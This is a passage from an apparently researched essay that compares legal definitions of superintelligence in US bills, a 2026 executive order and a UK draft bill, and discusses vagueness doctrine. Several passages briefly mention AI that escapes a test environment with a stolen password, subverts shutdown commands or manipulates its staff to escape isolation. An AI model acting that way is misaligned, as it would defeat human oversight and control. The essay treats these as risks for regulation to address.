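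The jury didn't answer that question either. After three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, it found that Musk had sued too late. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) notes that the jury made no ruling on the merits. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims (*Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, OPB, 2026). The trial therefore shows that a court can handle a dispute about an organisation devoted to AGI without defining the term, but it provides very little evidence of how a court would define AGI if it had to.

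### Why a criminal law is harder

OpenAI and Microsoft could accept a somewhat arbitrary decision about whether AGI had been reached because they had agreed on how to make it. If a panel wrongly verified AGI, Microsoft would lose money that it had knowingly put at risk. Some lawmakers want to make building superintelligence a crime. A developer accused under such a law could go to prison without ever having agreed to how superintelligence would be determined.

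Letting one side decide works especially badly for a ban on superintelligence. If the developer decides whether its own system qualifies, the ban has no effect. If a prosecutor decides after the system exists, the developer has to guess the decision beforehand, which the American vagueness doctrine exists to prevent.

A criminal law based on a measurable proxy would give fair warning of what it prohibits, but the proxy would have to track the danger closely. A wrong proxy in a contract sends money to the wrong company, while in a criminal law it could send someone to prison for building a harmless system or leave a dangerous one legal. Profit would not work as the proxy because it mostly comes after release. Companies can also fix a bad proxy faster than legislatures can. OpenAI and Microsoft made their definition largely irrelevant two months after confirming it, but a legislature may take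 years to amend a law and, in the United States, cannot make an act criminal after someone has done it.

A panel that examined a finished system would give the developer no more warning than a prosecutor would, and its finding might not be enough for a conviction. If five of nine experts judged a system to be a superintelligence, two companies could agree to be bound by that vote. But in a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and the defence could use the other four experts' testimony to raise that doubt.

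The panel would be more useful before training. A developer would submit its plans, the experts would approve or refuse them, and going ahead without approval would be the crime. The experts might still disagree about what superintelligence is, but a mistake would stop a project instead of sending someone to prison, and the court would only have to decide whether the developer had permission. The law would still need a clear rule about who has to apply. That rule could use a rough measure such as computing power, even if it covered some harmless projects, because their developers could still get approval after some delay and expense.

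## Two bills and an executive order in the United States

Two bills in the US Congress define superintelligence. One would have the government study it, and the other would make building it a crime. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", which complicated the vocabulary.

### Three conditions in the Hawley bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. Developers of very large models would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data or the models themselves on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

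The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that meets three conditions, concerning autonomy, cognitive ability and self-modification, or that someone could easily modify to meet all three.

The autonomy condition covers AI that can "operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments" in pursuit of broad objectives. A chess engine that can analyse one position for a week doesn't meet it, because a chessboard isn't an open-ended environment. An agent that spends two days on a single software bug might not qualify either, since its objective is narrow. The bill doesn't specify how long a "long stretch" is. METR's time horizon can't be used directly to measure this, because it is based on how long a task takes a person, not how long the model operates. A model with a long time horizon might do a person's 12-hour job in 20 minutes.

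To meet the cognitive condition, AI must "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", including decision-making and learning. Taken alone, this condition describes AGI, because it requires only human-level performance, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence is much smarter than the best human brains. The bill also doesn't specify which humans AI must match, so the standard could be an average adult or a leading expert.

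The self-modification condition is the most loosely worded. It requires that the AI could "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change or improve its own functions in ways that "could plausibly" get round human control. Because of these two qualifications, a coding agent that can edit the software it runs on might meet the condition even if it has never done anything wrong. But the condition also misses some obvious dangers. An agent that escaped its test environment with a stolen password would have got round human control without modifying itself. A model that trained a more capable successor would not have changed its own functions either, and Schuett's definition of recursive self-improvement misses the same case.

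The condition ends with the words "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity". A lawyer could read these words either as a further requirement that someone would have to prove or only as the sponsors' opinion of self-modifying AI.

Requiring all three conditions makes the definition much narrower than any one of them. AlphaZero improved itself by playing against itself, but only at board games, so it fails the other two conditions. A chatbot that gives expert answers on every subject but never acts for long fails the autonomy condition, unless it could "easily be modified" into an agent. That modification takes little software, so many chatbots probably meet the autonomy condition.

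The vagueness matters less than it might because no company's duties depend on the definition. The duty to take part in testing depends on training compute, which a developer can calculate. The term "artificial superintelligence" appears only in instructions to the Department of Energy, which would help Congress judge whether AI might reach that level and would propose responses, including nationalisation. An official who wasn't sure whether a system met the definition could describe the system in the report.

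The bill uses another very broad definition in the same way. The testing programme would collect data on "loss-of-control scenarios", which include any case where a system "behaves contrary to its instruction". A chatbot that writes 120 words when the user requested 100 meets this definition. A definition this broad would be absurd in a criminal law, but in a research programme it mainly creates extra paperwork.

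### How the Sanders bill's definition changed

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause work on advanced AI, which it identifies by training compute, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as a forced dissolution.

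The Sanders-Casar bill's definition of artificial superintelligence changed between the bill's announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' one-page summary from 3 September, said a system could qualify through either its abilities or the threat it posed. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints their revised description from 23 September. The table compares both versions with the Hawley bill.

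| | Hawley bill | Sanders bill, 3 September summary | Sanders bill, 23 September description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | Matches or exceeds people | Matches or exceeds people | Exceeds people |
| Range | Most domains or tasks | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains |
| Systems that someone could easily modify to qualify | Included | Included | Not mentioned |
| Other conditions that must also hold | Autonomy and possible self-modification | None | None |
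| Threat that qualifies a system by itself | None | Could disempower humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

The 3 September wording covers AGI almost by definition, since a system at about human level "matches" people. The range of tasks it requires is, if anything, easier to satisfy than the range in most definitions of AGI, because a broad range of tasks can be far fewer than most tasks. The Hawley bill uses the same "match or exceed" standard but narrows it with two more conditions.

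Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could qualify as AGI. If it did, the summary's definition would have made a new commercial product an illegal superintelligence.

The sponsors may not have intended this. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office on the same day as the summary, described the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence", which leaves out systems that only match it. Casar has since given a third description in an interview clip, Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, where he calls superintelligence AI so powerful that people can't control it or turn it off. That description defines superintelligence by controllability instead of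 intelligence. The two differ, since a simple computer worm can be very hard to stop and a highly intelligent system on a single machine may be easy to unplug.

The 23 September wording is narrower in two ways: a model must exceed people rather than match or exceed them, and it must do so in most fields rather than a broad range. Suppose there are ten equally broad fields, and a model is better than people in four, equal to them in three and worse in three. The 3 September wording covers this model because the model matches or exceeds people in seven fields, which is surely a broad range. The 23 September wording doesn't, because the model exceeds people in only four fields, which is not most.

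But the exemption may not last. If the next version improves slightly in two of the fields where the model was equal to people, it will exceed them in six out of ten and become illegal. A developer near the threshold could stop improving its model, or deliberately keep it poor in a few fields where customers don't need it. Keeping it poor in those fields would keep the model legal, but might do little for safety if it were still excellent at AI research.

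Which human AI is compared with matters even more than the change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds". The average adult can't solve Olympiad problems, debug a large codebase or summarise a tax treaty, so leading models may already exceed that person in most fields that don't involve a body. If the comparison is with the best specialist in each field, the definition is much closer to Bostrom's and doesn't cover current products. The sponsors don't specify in their descriptions which comparison they mean. Adding "the best human experts" would narrow the ban more than the September revision did.

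The 23 September description lacks the phrase about easy modification. Without it, a developer could avoid the definition by selling a system with its memory or tools switched off and letting the customer switch them on. The phrase means that anyone applying the law has to consider everything a customer might add. Such additions can matter a great deal. In ARC Prize's tests of Astra, different software around the model raised its score sharply without any retraining.

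### A general model, a chess engine and a cyber system

Three example systems show where the definitions differ. GPT-6 Astra is a general model, Stockfish is a chess engine, and the third, a hypothetical cyber system, breaks into computer networks better than any person can but has no other ability.

| System | Hawley bill | Sanders bill, 3 September | Sanders bill, 23 September |
|---|---|---|---|
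| GPT-6 Astra | Arguable | Probably covered | Depends on which people it must exceed |
| Stockfish | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Cyber system | Not covered | Covered if it could undermine the US government | Covered if it could overthrow the government or otherwise destroy or disempower humanity |

It is hard to say whether the Hawley bill covers Astra because each of the bill's conditions is open to dispute. OpenAI's agents can work for hours, but people often have to step in. Current models are strong in many fields but weak at remembering what they learn. Whether Astra could modify itself in a way that weakens human control depends partly on what access its operator gives it. The 3 September definition avoids most of these disputes because it requires only a broad range of abilities, not autonomy. It would probably cover several older models too.

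Stockfish far exceeds people at chess, but chess is one domain, and no easy modification would make it good at most others. All three definitions therefore correctly exclude superhuman narrow AI, at least when it is harmless.

Harmful narrow AI is harder to cover. The cyber system fails every test of general ability, so only the threat test in the Sanders bill could cover it (a British bill also defines superintelligence by threat). The 3 September wording included AI that could undermine the US government, and a tool that could read officials' email or alter tax records might well do that. Changing this to "overthrowing" raises the standard considerably, because few cyberattacks, however serious, would bring down a government.

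It also matters whether the system or a person does the planning. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, says the threat test covers systems able to "plan and execute" the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The cyber system could carry out attacks but could not plan how to use them to seize power. If the system has to do both, it would not count as a superintelligence even if a person planned the campaign and used it for every break-in. If the law counted the person's planning, it would cover many more tools, including some that companies use to find and repair weaknesses in their own networks.

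Someone would also have to assess the threat before it happened. A tester can check whether a model breaks into a simulated network, but nobody can run a realistic trial of disempowering humanity. The finding would therefore rest on expert opinion about how far simulated results apply to the real world.

The Hawley bill, by contrast, doesn't count the cyber system as superintelligence, but it includes threats to critical infrastructure among the incidents its testers would investigate. This is a better description of the danger. However, the bill requires testing only for very large models, so it might miss a specialised cyber system if it is small.

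The Sanders bill also covers dangerous capabilities in systems that aren't superintelligent. The new department would supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. An agent that gets round a shutdown command may be using general planning and programming skills, which are much harder to remove than knowledge of a subject.

Casar adds in the Orlando Advocate release that the bill would halt AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans". The provision's scope depends largely on what "instead of humans" means. If it means that people take no part, the provision would not cover today's coding agents, since Anthropic's index found that people still took part in every area of its research as of August. If it covers any research task that a person used to do, the provision would apply to work that leading AI companies now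 do every day.

### Why a criminal law can't be vague

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the federal government from taking away a person's liberty without due process of law. Courts have long held that this rules out convictions under hopelessly vague statutes, because such statutes don't give people fair warning of what is forbidden and let police, prosecutors and juries decide case by case whom to punish.

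The second reason was central to *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983). A California law required people who loitered or wandered the streets to show "credible and reliable" identification when an officer demanded it. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it left each officer to decide which identification qualified. Similarly, a prosecutor who alone decided whether "human" meant an average adult or a top expert could choose which AI companies to charge.

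A law may still use words of degree. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges applying the rule had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime, estimate its risk and decide whether that risk was serious enough. The Court distinguished this from the many laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

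This distinction is fairly favourable to the ability test in the Sanders bill. A court would examine a real system, and experts could testify about how it performed in each field. "Most domains" is imprecise, but it isn't obviously worse than words that judges already accept. The threat test is more vulnerable because humanity has never been disempowered, so the jury would have to imagine how it might happen and then decide whether this system was capable of it.

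Two other features could help the bill survive a vagueness challenge. In a 1982 case about shops selling drug paraphernalia, the Supreme Court said that judges can tolerate more vagueness in business regulation, partly because businesses can consult the law in advance or ask a regulator to clarify it. AI companies have lawyers, and the bill would give them a regulator. The Court also said that a law is less likely to be unfairly vague if it punishes only people with a guilty state of mind. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill's prison sentences would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside companies, who violate the law recklessly.

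Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. An executive who went ahead after the company's own testers warned that the next model would outperform experts in nearly everything would be much more likely to be found reckless than a programmer who had no reason to suspect it. This standard protects people who don't know what their system can do, but it gives less help to an executive who knows what the system can do and is unsure whether the law counts that as exceeding humans.

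If the definition were unclear but not hopelessly so, a court would probably narrow it instead of striking it down. American judges traditionally resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They might therefore decide that the ban covers only systems that exceed the best experts, and in most fields by a clear margin. Companies would then know what was banned, but the ban might cover much less than Sanders and Casar want.

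The sponsors justify the 20-year maximum by comparing it with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The harms they fear may well be comparable, but the offences are less so, because a company doesn't come to possess a nuclear weapon by gradually improving a product it already sells legally. A developer could reach superintelligence that way and might not know which update had done it.

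The bill reduces this problem with a licensing system. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that once the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the new department, and models would need approval before release. In most cases a prosecutor could therefore charge a developer with working during the pause or without permission. Those charges depend on training compute and official records, so the jury wouldn't have to decide what superintelligence is.

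The definition would still guide the department when it decided what to refuse. It would also matter in court if a small developer built a dangerous system without needing a charter, or if an approved model turned out to be more capable than anyone expected. In the second case, imprisoning people who had told the department everything they knew would be unfair, so a careful drafter would protect them explicitly.

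### Objections and replies

Most of the public argument has been about whether to have a ban at all. When critics accused Sanders of alarmism, he replied that it was better than being a parent or grandparent "asleep at the wheel", according to Common Dreams. This is a reasonable defence of acting under uncertainty, but it would support almost any precaution, so it doesn't help choose between definitions.

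Trump's objection is economic. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Sanders replied that Trump has very little understanding of the issue and is mainly worried about the cost of a slowdown. The objection applies more to the pause than to the ban. A permanent ban on a technology that nobody has built costs little at first, but the pause would immediately stop the leading companies from developing their next models. Under the 3 September definition, the ban could also have been expensive, since it probably covered products that companies already sold.

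A common objection to any strict limit is that China would carry on. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and the bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. The comparison shows that rivals can cooperate when both are afraid, but also that cooperation is much easier when the banned object is easy to recognise. The 1987 treaty eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, which inspectors could count. American and Chinese inspectors would have great difficulty agreeing on whether a model exceeded people in most domains.

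Some employees of AI companies support the bill. In the Los Angeles Times report, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't be playing such games. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome on the current path. Their support is evidence that people close to the technology take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show whether they could apply the bill's definition to the models they work on.

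The Hawley bill demands much less but has also met resistance. *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reported in March that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican on the committee considering the bill, had joined as a cosponsor. It said that because she chairs a subcommittee, the bill might now have enough influence behind it to get a hearing, but that the AI industry's opposition could still stop it.

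Neither bill had got beyond committee in the latest available reports. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed no action on the Hawley bill since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. In early November, Tom's Guide said the Sanders bill was still in committee. Sanders and Casar had said it should be a priority for Democrats if they won both chambers in that month's elections. But any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. They could then specify which humans a superintelligence has to exceed.

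### Calling all AI "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. As far as the law permits, federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, reports, websites and policy documents. They don't have to change existing regulations, contracts or grants. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the order's full text.

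Trump had announced the idea at the UN a week earlier, saying the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake". Hindustan Times also describes the order as an attempt to improve the technology's image, and mentions a poll in which 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI.

For now, the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever existing federal law defines as artificial intelligence. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), summarises that definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The definition has no minimum level of ability, so a spam filter, a route planner and the chess engine Stockfish are all Super Intelligence in federal correspondence, although neither bill would count any of them as superintelligence. Wiley Rein concludes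 that federal law will cover the same technologies as before until Congress amends it.

The order also calls for a new definition. It gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to send the president proposed legislation. The order doesn't require him or Trump to publish the proposal. Trump could adopt a new definition for the agencies' own documents, but only Congress could put it into the statutes.

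The order requires the new definition to reflect the capabilities described in the order's opening section. That section describes today's leading systems as amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking creativity in science, medicine and other fields. The order does not require a system to exceed people at anything. A definition that followed these instructions closely would probably cover the commercial models of 2026, which someone trying to separate superintelligence from everyday AI would want to exclude.

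If Congress passed the Sanders bill, the renaming wouldn't change what the ban covered, because the bill has its own definition of artificial superintelligence and a president can't amend a statute by executive order. But the law would be harder to explain, since officials following the order would have to write that Super Intelligence is legal and that artificial superintelligence is a crime. If one agency offered grants for Super Intelligence research while another threatened superintelligence researchers with prison, a small company might reasonably be confused.

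A statute that banned developing superintelligence without defining the word would be much easier to challenge. A court would look for the word's ordinary meaning and find Bostrom's definition in the research literature but something close to "any AI" in official documents. The defence could cite the executive order as evidence that people have to guess what the law prohibits.

Congress could create a similar problem by adopting the new federal definition and later passing a ban that refers to it. The ban would then cover ordinary products, even if everyone who voted for it had Bostrom's machine in mind. Changing the federal definition of AI could also affect other laws that rely on it. Kratsios's proposal has to include any amendments needed to keep the statutes consistent. The Hawley bill avoids this risk because it defines both artificial intelligence and superintelligence itself.

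People debating AI had mixed up the two meanings before Trump signed the order. At the UN he said, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Casar responded that experts were warning superintelligence could kill countless people, and that Trump wanted to encourage it. Common Dreams wrote that Trump seemed unaware that the word has a specific meaning in AI. If so, he was promising to encourage AI in general, and Casar was answering a claim Trump hadn't quite made. They would still disagree, because Trump opposes restricting even the systems Casar wants to ban.

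Companies had also loosened the word's meaning. In 2025 Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence" that would help people pursue their own goals. That sounds like a very good everyday assistant, though he presumably also meant it to exceed human ability. Microsoft formed a superintelligence team later that year. Its head, Mustafa Suleyman, uses "humanist superintelligence" to mean advanced AI that stays under human control and is often specialised, for example in medical diagnosis. A superhuman diagnostic system would be narrow AI on Morris and colleagues' grid and would not meet the "most domains" test in either bill.

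A statute that defines superintelligence wouldn't make a product illegal just because its maker used that name. But a prosecutor trying to prove recklessness could show the jury an executive's promise to build superintelligence. Drafters could avoid much of the confusion by following Schuett's advice about the term "AI" and leaving "superintelligence" out of the operative rule. A ban on "prohibited systems", defined by their abilities, would cover the same machines regardless of what a president or the maker called them.

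## The British bill that defines superintelligence by its threat to the state

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025, eleven months before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. It described superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, a definition at least as demanding as Bostrom's.

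The signatories were an odd mixture that included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 members of the public also signed. The statement was short and left the legal drafting to others, which probably helped it attract signatures.

### Whether a ban needs a definition

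Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated the statement with the physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute. Ball objected that nobody can define superintelligence in a statute without also banning beneficial systems. A law based on the statement's own description, for example, would ban an AI that outperformed every scientist, even though that ability might let it find a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

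Tegmark replied that safety standards can specify harms instead. Under such a standard, a developer might have to show that its system won't help anyone make a biological weapon or overthrow a government, much as a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe. A system that cured Alzheimer's and met the standard would be legal, however intelligent it was. This is a good answer to Ball's point about definitions, but it moves the difficulty to the tests, because a developer has no equivalent of a clinical trial for checking whether its system would help someone overthrow a government.

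Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI risk, has asked whether a ban needs a precise definition. One answer is that it doesn't, because the law can target precursors and stop a project long before anyone has to decide whether the result is superintelligent. English law treats burglary similarly. Someone who leaves home with a crowbar, intending to break into a house, has already committed an offence. The offence depends on intent because most people who carry crowbars use them for work. Intent is a less useful test for AI, because a company may intend only to build a better coding assistant while doing much of the work that leads to superintelligence.

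### The definition, phrase by phrase

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill defines superintelligence by the harm it could do, and it also restricts precursors. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. He did so under the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that gives backbenchers a few minutes in the Commons to argue for a bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

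*Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the bill's definition of a superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage" to Britain's security "because of" its power to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities as they do their jobs. The full draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has nearly the same wording and identifies the authorities as the armed forces, the UK government, the intelligence services and the police.

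The British bill's definition doesn't refer to intelligence, so nobody has to decide whether "human" means an average adult or a leading expert, a question that both American bills leave open. The Sanders bill also has a threat test, but only as an alternative to its test of ability. ControlAI doesn't always define superintelligence by the threat it poses. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay by Leahy and Alfour for ControlAI, describes superintelligence as systems powerful enough to outsmart, outdo and outcompete humans.

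The draft's term "AI system" covers anything that adapts its behaviour in ways its developers didn't fully specify, which must include spam filters. This breadth is harmless because the rest of the definition excludes them.

The word "can" matters much more, because a system qualifies by what it could do, even if it has never damaged anything and its owner has no wish to let it. The definition also doesn't require the system to act alone. The draft's definition of precursors explains at length what it means for a system to do something "independently", so a judge might conclude that ControlAI left the word out of the main definition on purpose. In that case, a tool under complete human control could be a superintelligence. Sobel's earlier amendment to a cyber security bill, which would have let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency, was narrower. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch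 Amendment* defines superintelligence there as AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability.

The draft doesn't define "serious damage" or "security". British judges have long experience with national security and usually defer to ministers about it, but in a criminal trial a jury would have to decide whether those terms applied. Switching off the country's air-defence radar would clearly be serious damage, but publishing a minister's private messages might not be.

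The phrase "because of" in the definition means that the damage must come from the AI overcoming the authorities. A badly made AI controller that blacked out half the country wouldn't qualify, because the blackout would come from the controller's faults. A model that taught a terrorist to make a virus probably wouldn't qualify either, because the damage would come from the disease. The draft treats the ability to teach this as a precursor.

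Any one of the five verbs is enough to meet the definition. An AI could neutralise the army by disabling its communications, or subvert a ministry by blackmailing its officials. It could displace a government with the government's consent, if ministers handed over more and more decisions until they could no longer manage without it. "Circumvent" is the easiest verb to satisfy, since even a burglar circumvents the police by avoiding being seen. "Render ineffective" covers most of what the others miss. The verbs are so broad that ordinary products fall outside the definition mainly because they can't do serious damage.

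The bill's list of authorities is surprisingly short and leaves out Parliament, the courts, and the Scottish and Welsh governments. A system that could secretly rewrite court judgments would count as superintelligence only if it also obstructed an authority on the list, such as the police.

### Offences, precursors and the treaty

The draft makes it an offence to intentionally or recklessly develop a superintelligence or help develop one, or to intentionally deploy or operate one. An individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court would normally order that the model and the equipment behind it be destroyed. The ban also applies to the government.

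The draft sorts precursors into three kinds and treats each differently. The Home Secretary could add to each list.

| Kind of precursor | What the draft names | What the law would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Computing power for AI | Make designated suppliers record who uses it, how much and, if they know, for what |
| Skill | Cyberattack, harmful manipulation of people, acquiring money, developing weapons and similar technology | Make developers take precautions against material improvements |
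| Accelerant | Automated AI research and development | Ban it, with the same penalties as for superintelligence |

Prosecutors could therefore win a conviction for automating AI research without having to prove the hardest point, that a superintelligence existed or was likely. The draft also counts any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill as helping to develop superintelligence, so such activity would also carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

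Some of the skills resemble services that people already sell. A company that trains a model to find weaknesses in its clients' networks is also improving the model's ability to break into networks without permission. The skill of acquiring money covers being able to earn enough independently to buy "infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources", and the draft sets no minimum amount. An agent that ran a small online shop and paid for its own advertising might have that skill. Read literally, the draft would make improving that agent a far more serious crime than most frauds the agent could commit.

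The ban on automated AI research applies when AI systems act with "material autonomy". This means they determine or materially influence the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved these before each material stage. Anthropic says Claude already "leads" about a quarter of its AI research work under human supervision. Whether that would be legal in Britain under the bill would depend on how often the supervisor approves the next step.

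For precursor skills, the draft still counts a system as independent if a person's involvement is "nominal or perfunctory". It has no such wording for research, so a researcher who approved every plan without reading it might keep the project legal.

The offences cover only work done at least substantially in the UK. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would be exposed, but OpenAI's work in California would not. The draft therefore requires the Home Secretary to seek a treaty that bans superintelligence worldwide, restricts precursors and provides for inspections. The treaty should also let its members put pressure on countries that stay out. Until other governments agree to such a treaty, the minister would have to convene or co-host a ministerial meeting at least every six months.

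Leahy and Alfour's advice doesn't fit the draft very well. They think a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, but they oppose unilateral bans on precursors, which also have military, scientific and economic uses. For precursors they want agreements that take effect only after enough countries have joined. They are writing about the United States and mainly about data centres, but the same reasoning would apply to automated AI research, which the draft would ban in Britain without waiting for other countries.

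### Three imagined systems

The first imagined system is a narrow cyber weapon, like the one that only the threat test in the Sanders bill could cover. It could disable the army's communications or lock the police out of their records, so it meets the British definition, although neither Morris and colleagues nor Bostrom would call it a superintelligence. The definition is too broad if the rule is aimed at superintelligence in the usual sense, but if the rule is aimed at threats to the state, it works well and only the label is wrong. British intelligence agencies might disagree, because a weapon they built for use against foreign networks would usually work on British ones too, and the ban has no exception for the agencies.

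The problem extends beyond weapons. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that a cyberattack in late November 2026 forced services offline at Britain's work and pensions ministry, and that Prime Minister Andy Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. If the attackers used a model that anyone can buy, a commercial product helped to stop part of the government from doing its job. A court would have to decide whether the damage was serious enough, and how much of it came from the model's capability rather than the attackers'.

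The second system is a research assistant that outperforms every scientist in every field, but it runs on an isolated computer and only answers questions from its staff. Bostrom would call it a superintelligence. Whether it meets the British definition depends on whether "can" refers to what the system can do as installed or what it could do if connected to a network. As installed, it could harm the state only through the people who read its answers. The Hawley bill covers systems that someone could easily modify to qualify, but ControlAI's draft has no equivalent provision. The developer might still break the law during development if the assistant did AI research or became very good at designing weapons without human direction.

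Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would see this example as a reason to stop talking about intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, matters more. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far better tools, so better brains alone didn't make people powerful. On this view, the isolated assistant is extremely capable but has very little power, and will stay that way unless somebody gives it access to the outside world.

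This supports the British definition up to a point. The definition measures the ability to overcome soldiers, police and ministers, which is much closer to power than an average of test scores is. But Narayanan and Kapoor treat power as something that people can grant or withhold after a system exists, by limiting its access, monitoring it and making institutions more resilient. They oppose trying to stop the spread of the technology itself. Their argument therefore supports a rule about deployment better than it supports life sentences for developers. ControlAI could reply that a capable enough system might get out of the isolated computer by manipulating the staff running it, and so gain power without anyone granting it. The disagreement is mostly about how likely that is, which the wording of a statute can't settle.

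In the third case, a company trains a general model, tests it carefully and finds nothing alarming. A year after release, a user discovers that it can impersonate ministers convincingly enough to send army units to the wrong places. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, the model was already a superintelligence when the company began selling it.

The draft includes several protections for people in this position. Developing such a model would be an offence only if the company was reckless. A court would presume a substantial risk if the work had materially improved a precursor skill, but it would still have to ask whether a reasonable developer would have gone ahead. Breaking the official precautions would count heavily against the company. Individuals would have a defence if they could show that they didn't intend to contribute to an offence, couldn't reasonably have known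 that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Ministers would also have to set up a scheme so that fear of prosecution didn't deter people from reporting accidents. A careful company would probably avoid conviction, but it would have had no warning that its product was illegal.

### Showing the capability before harm

As with the Sanders bill's threat test, testers can measure only parts of the capability, such as whether a model persuades volunteers playing civil servants to bend the rules. They can't test the model against the real institutions, whose staff would notice the attack, disconnect machines and phone each other.

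The draft's precursor skills are a practical substitute because testers can examine each one separately. The draft describes them as abilities in which greater proficiency reasonably indicates that a system is closer to superintelligence. Regulations could set test thresholds as evidence, but not conclusive evidence, of a material improvement, so an expert could still argue that a test was out of date. This avoids writing a benchmark into the statute, but it makes the result harder for a developer to predict.

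Under the bill, inspectors could enter premises, require access to any AI system and test it without the company watching. They could also forbid the company to keep the questions or the detailed results. That would make it much harder to train a model for the test. At present, the government's AI Security Institute evaluates models only when companies agree to it, according to a guest commentary published by the defence think tank RUSI.

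If a precursor skill approached a dangerous level, the Home Secretary could order the developer to stop or change its work for up to six months, with renewals, even if nobody had broken the law. The minister would have to reasonably believe that there was a material risk to national security and explain the evidence. I think a definition by harm works best here, because evidence too weak to send anyone to prison may still be strong enough to justify switching a system off for a few months.

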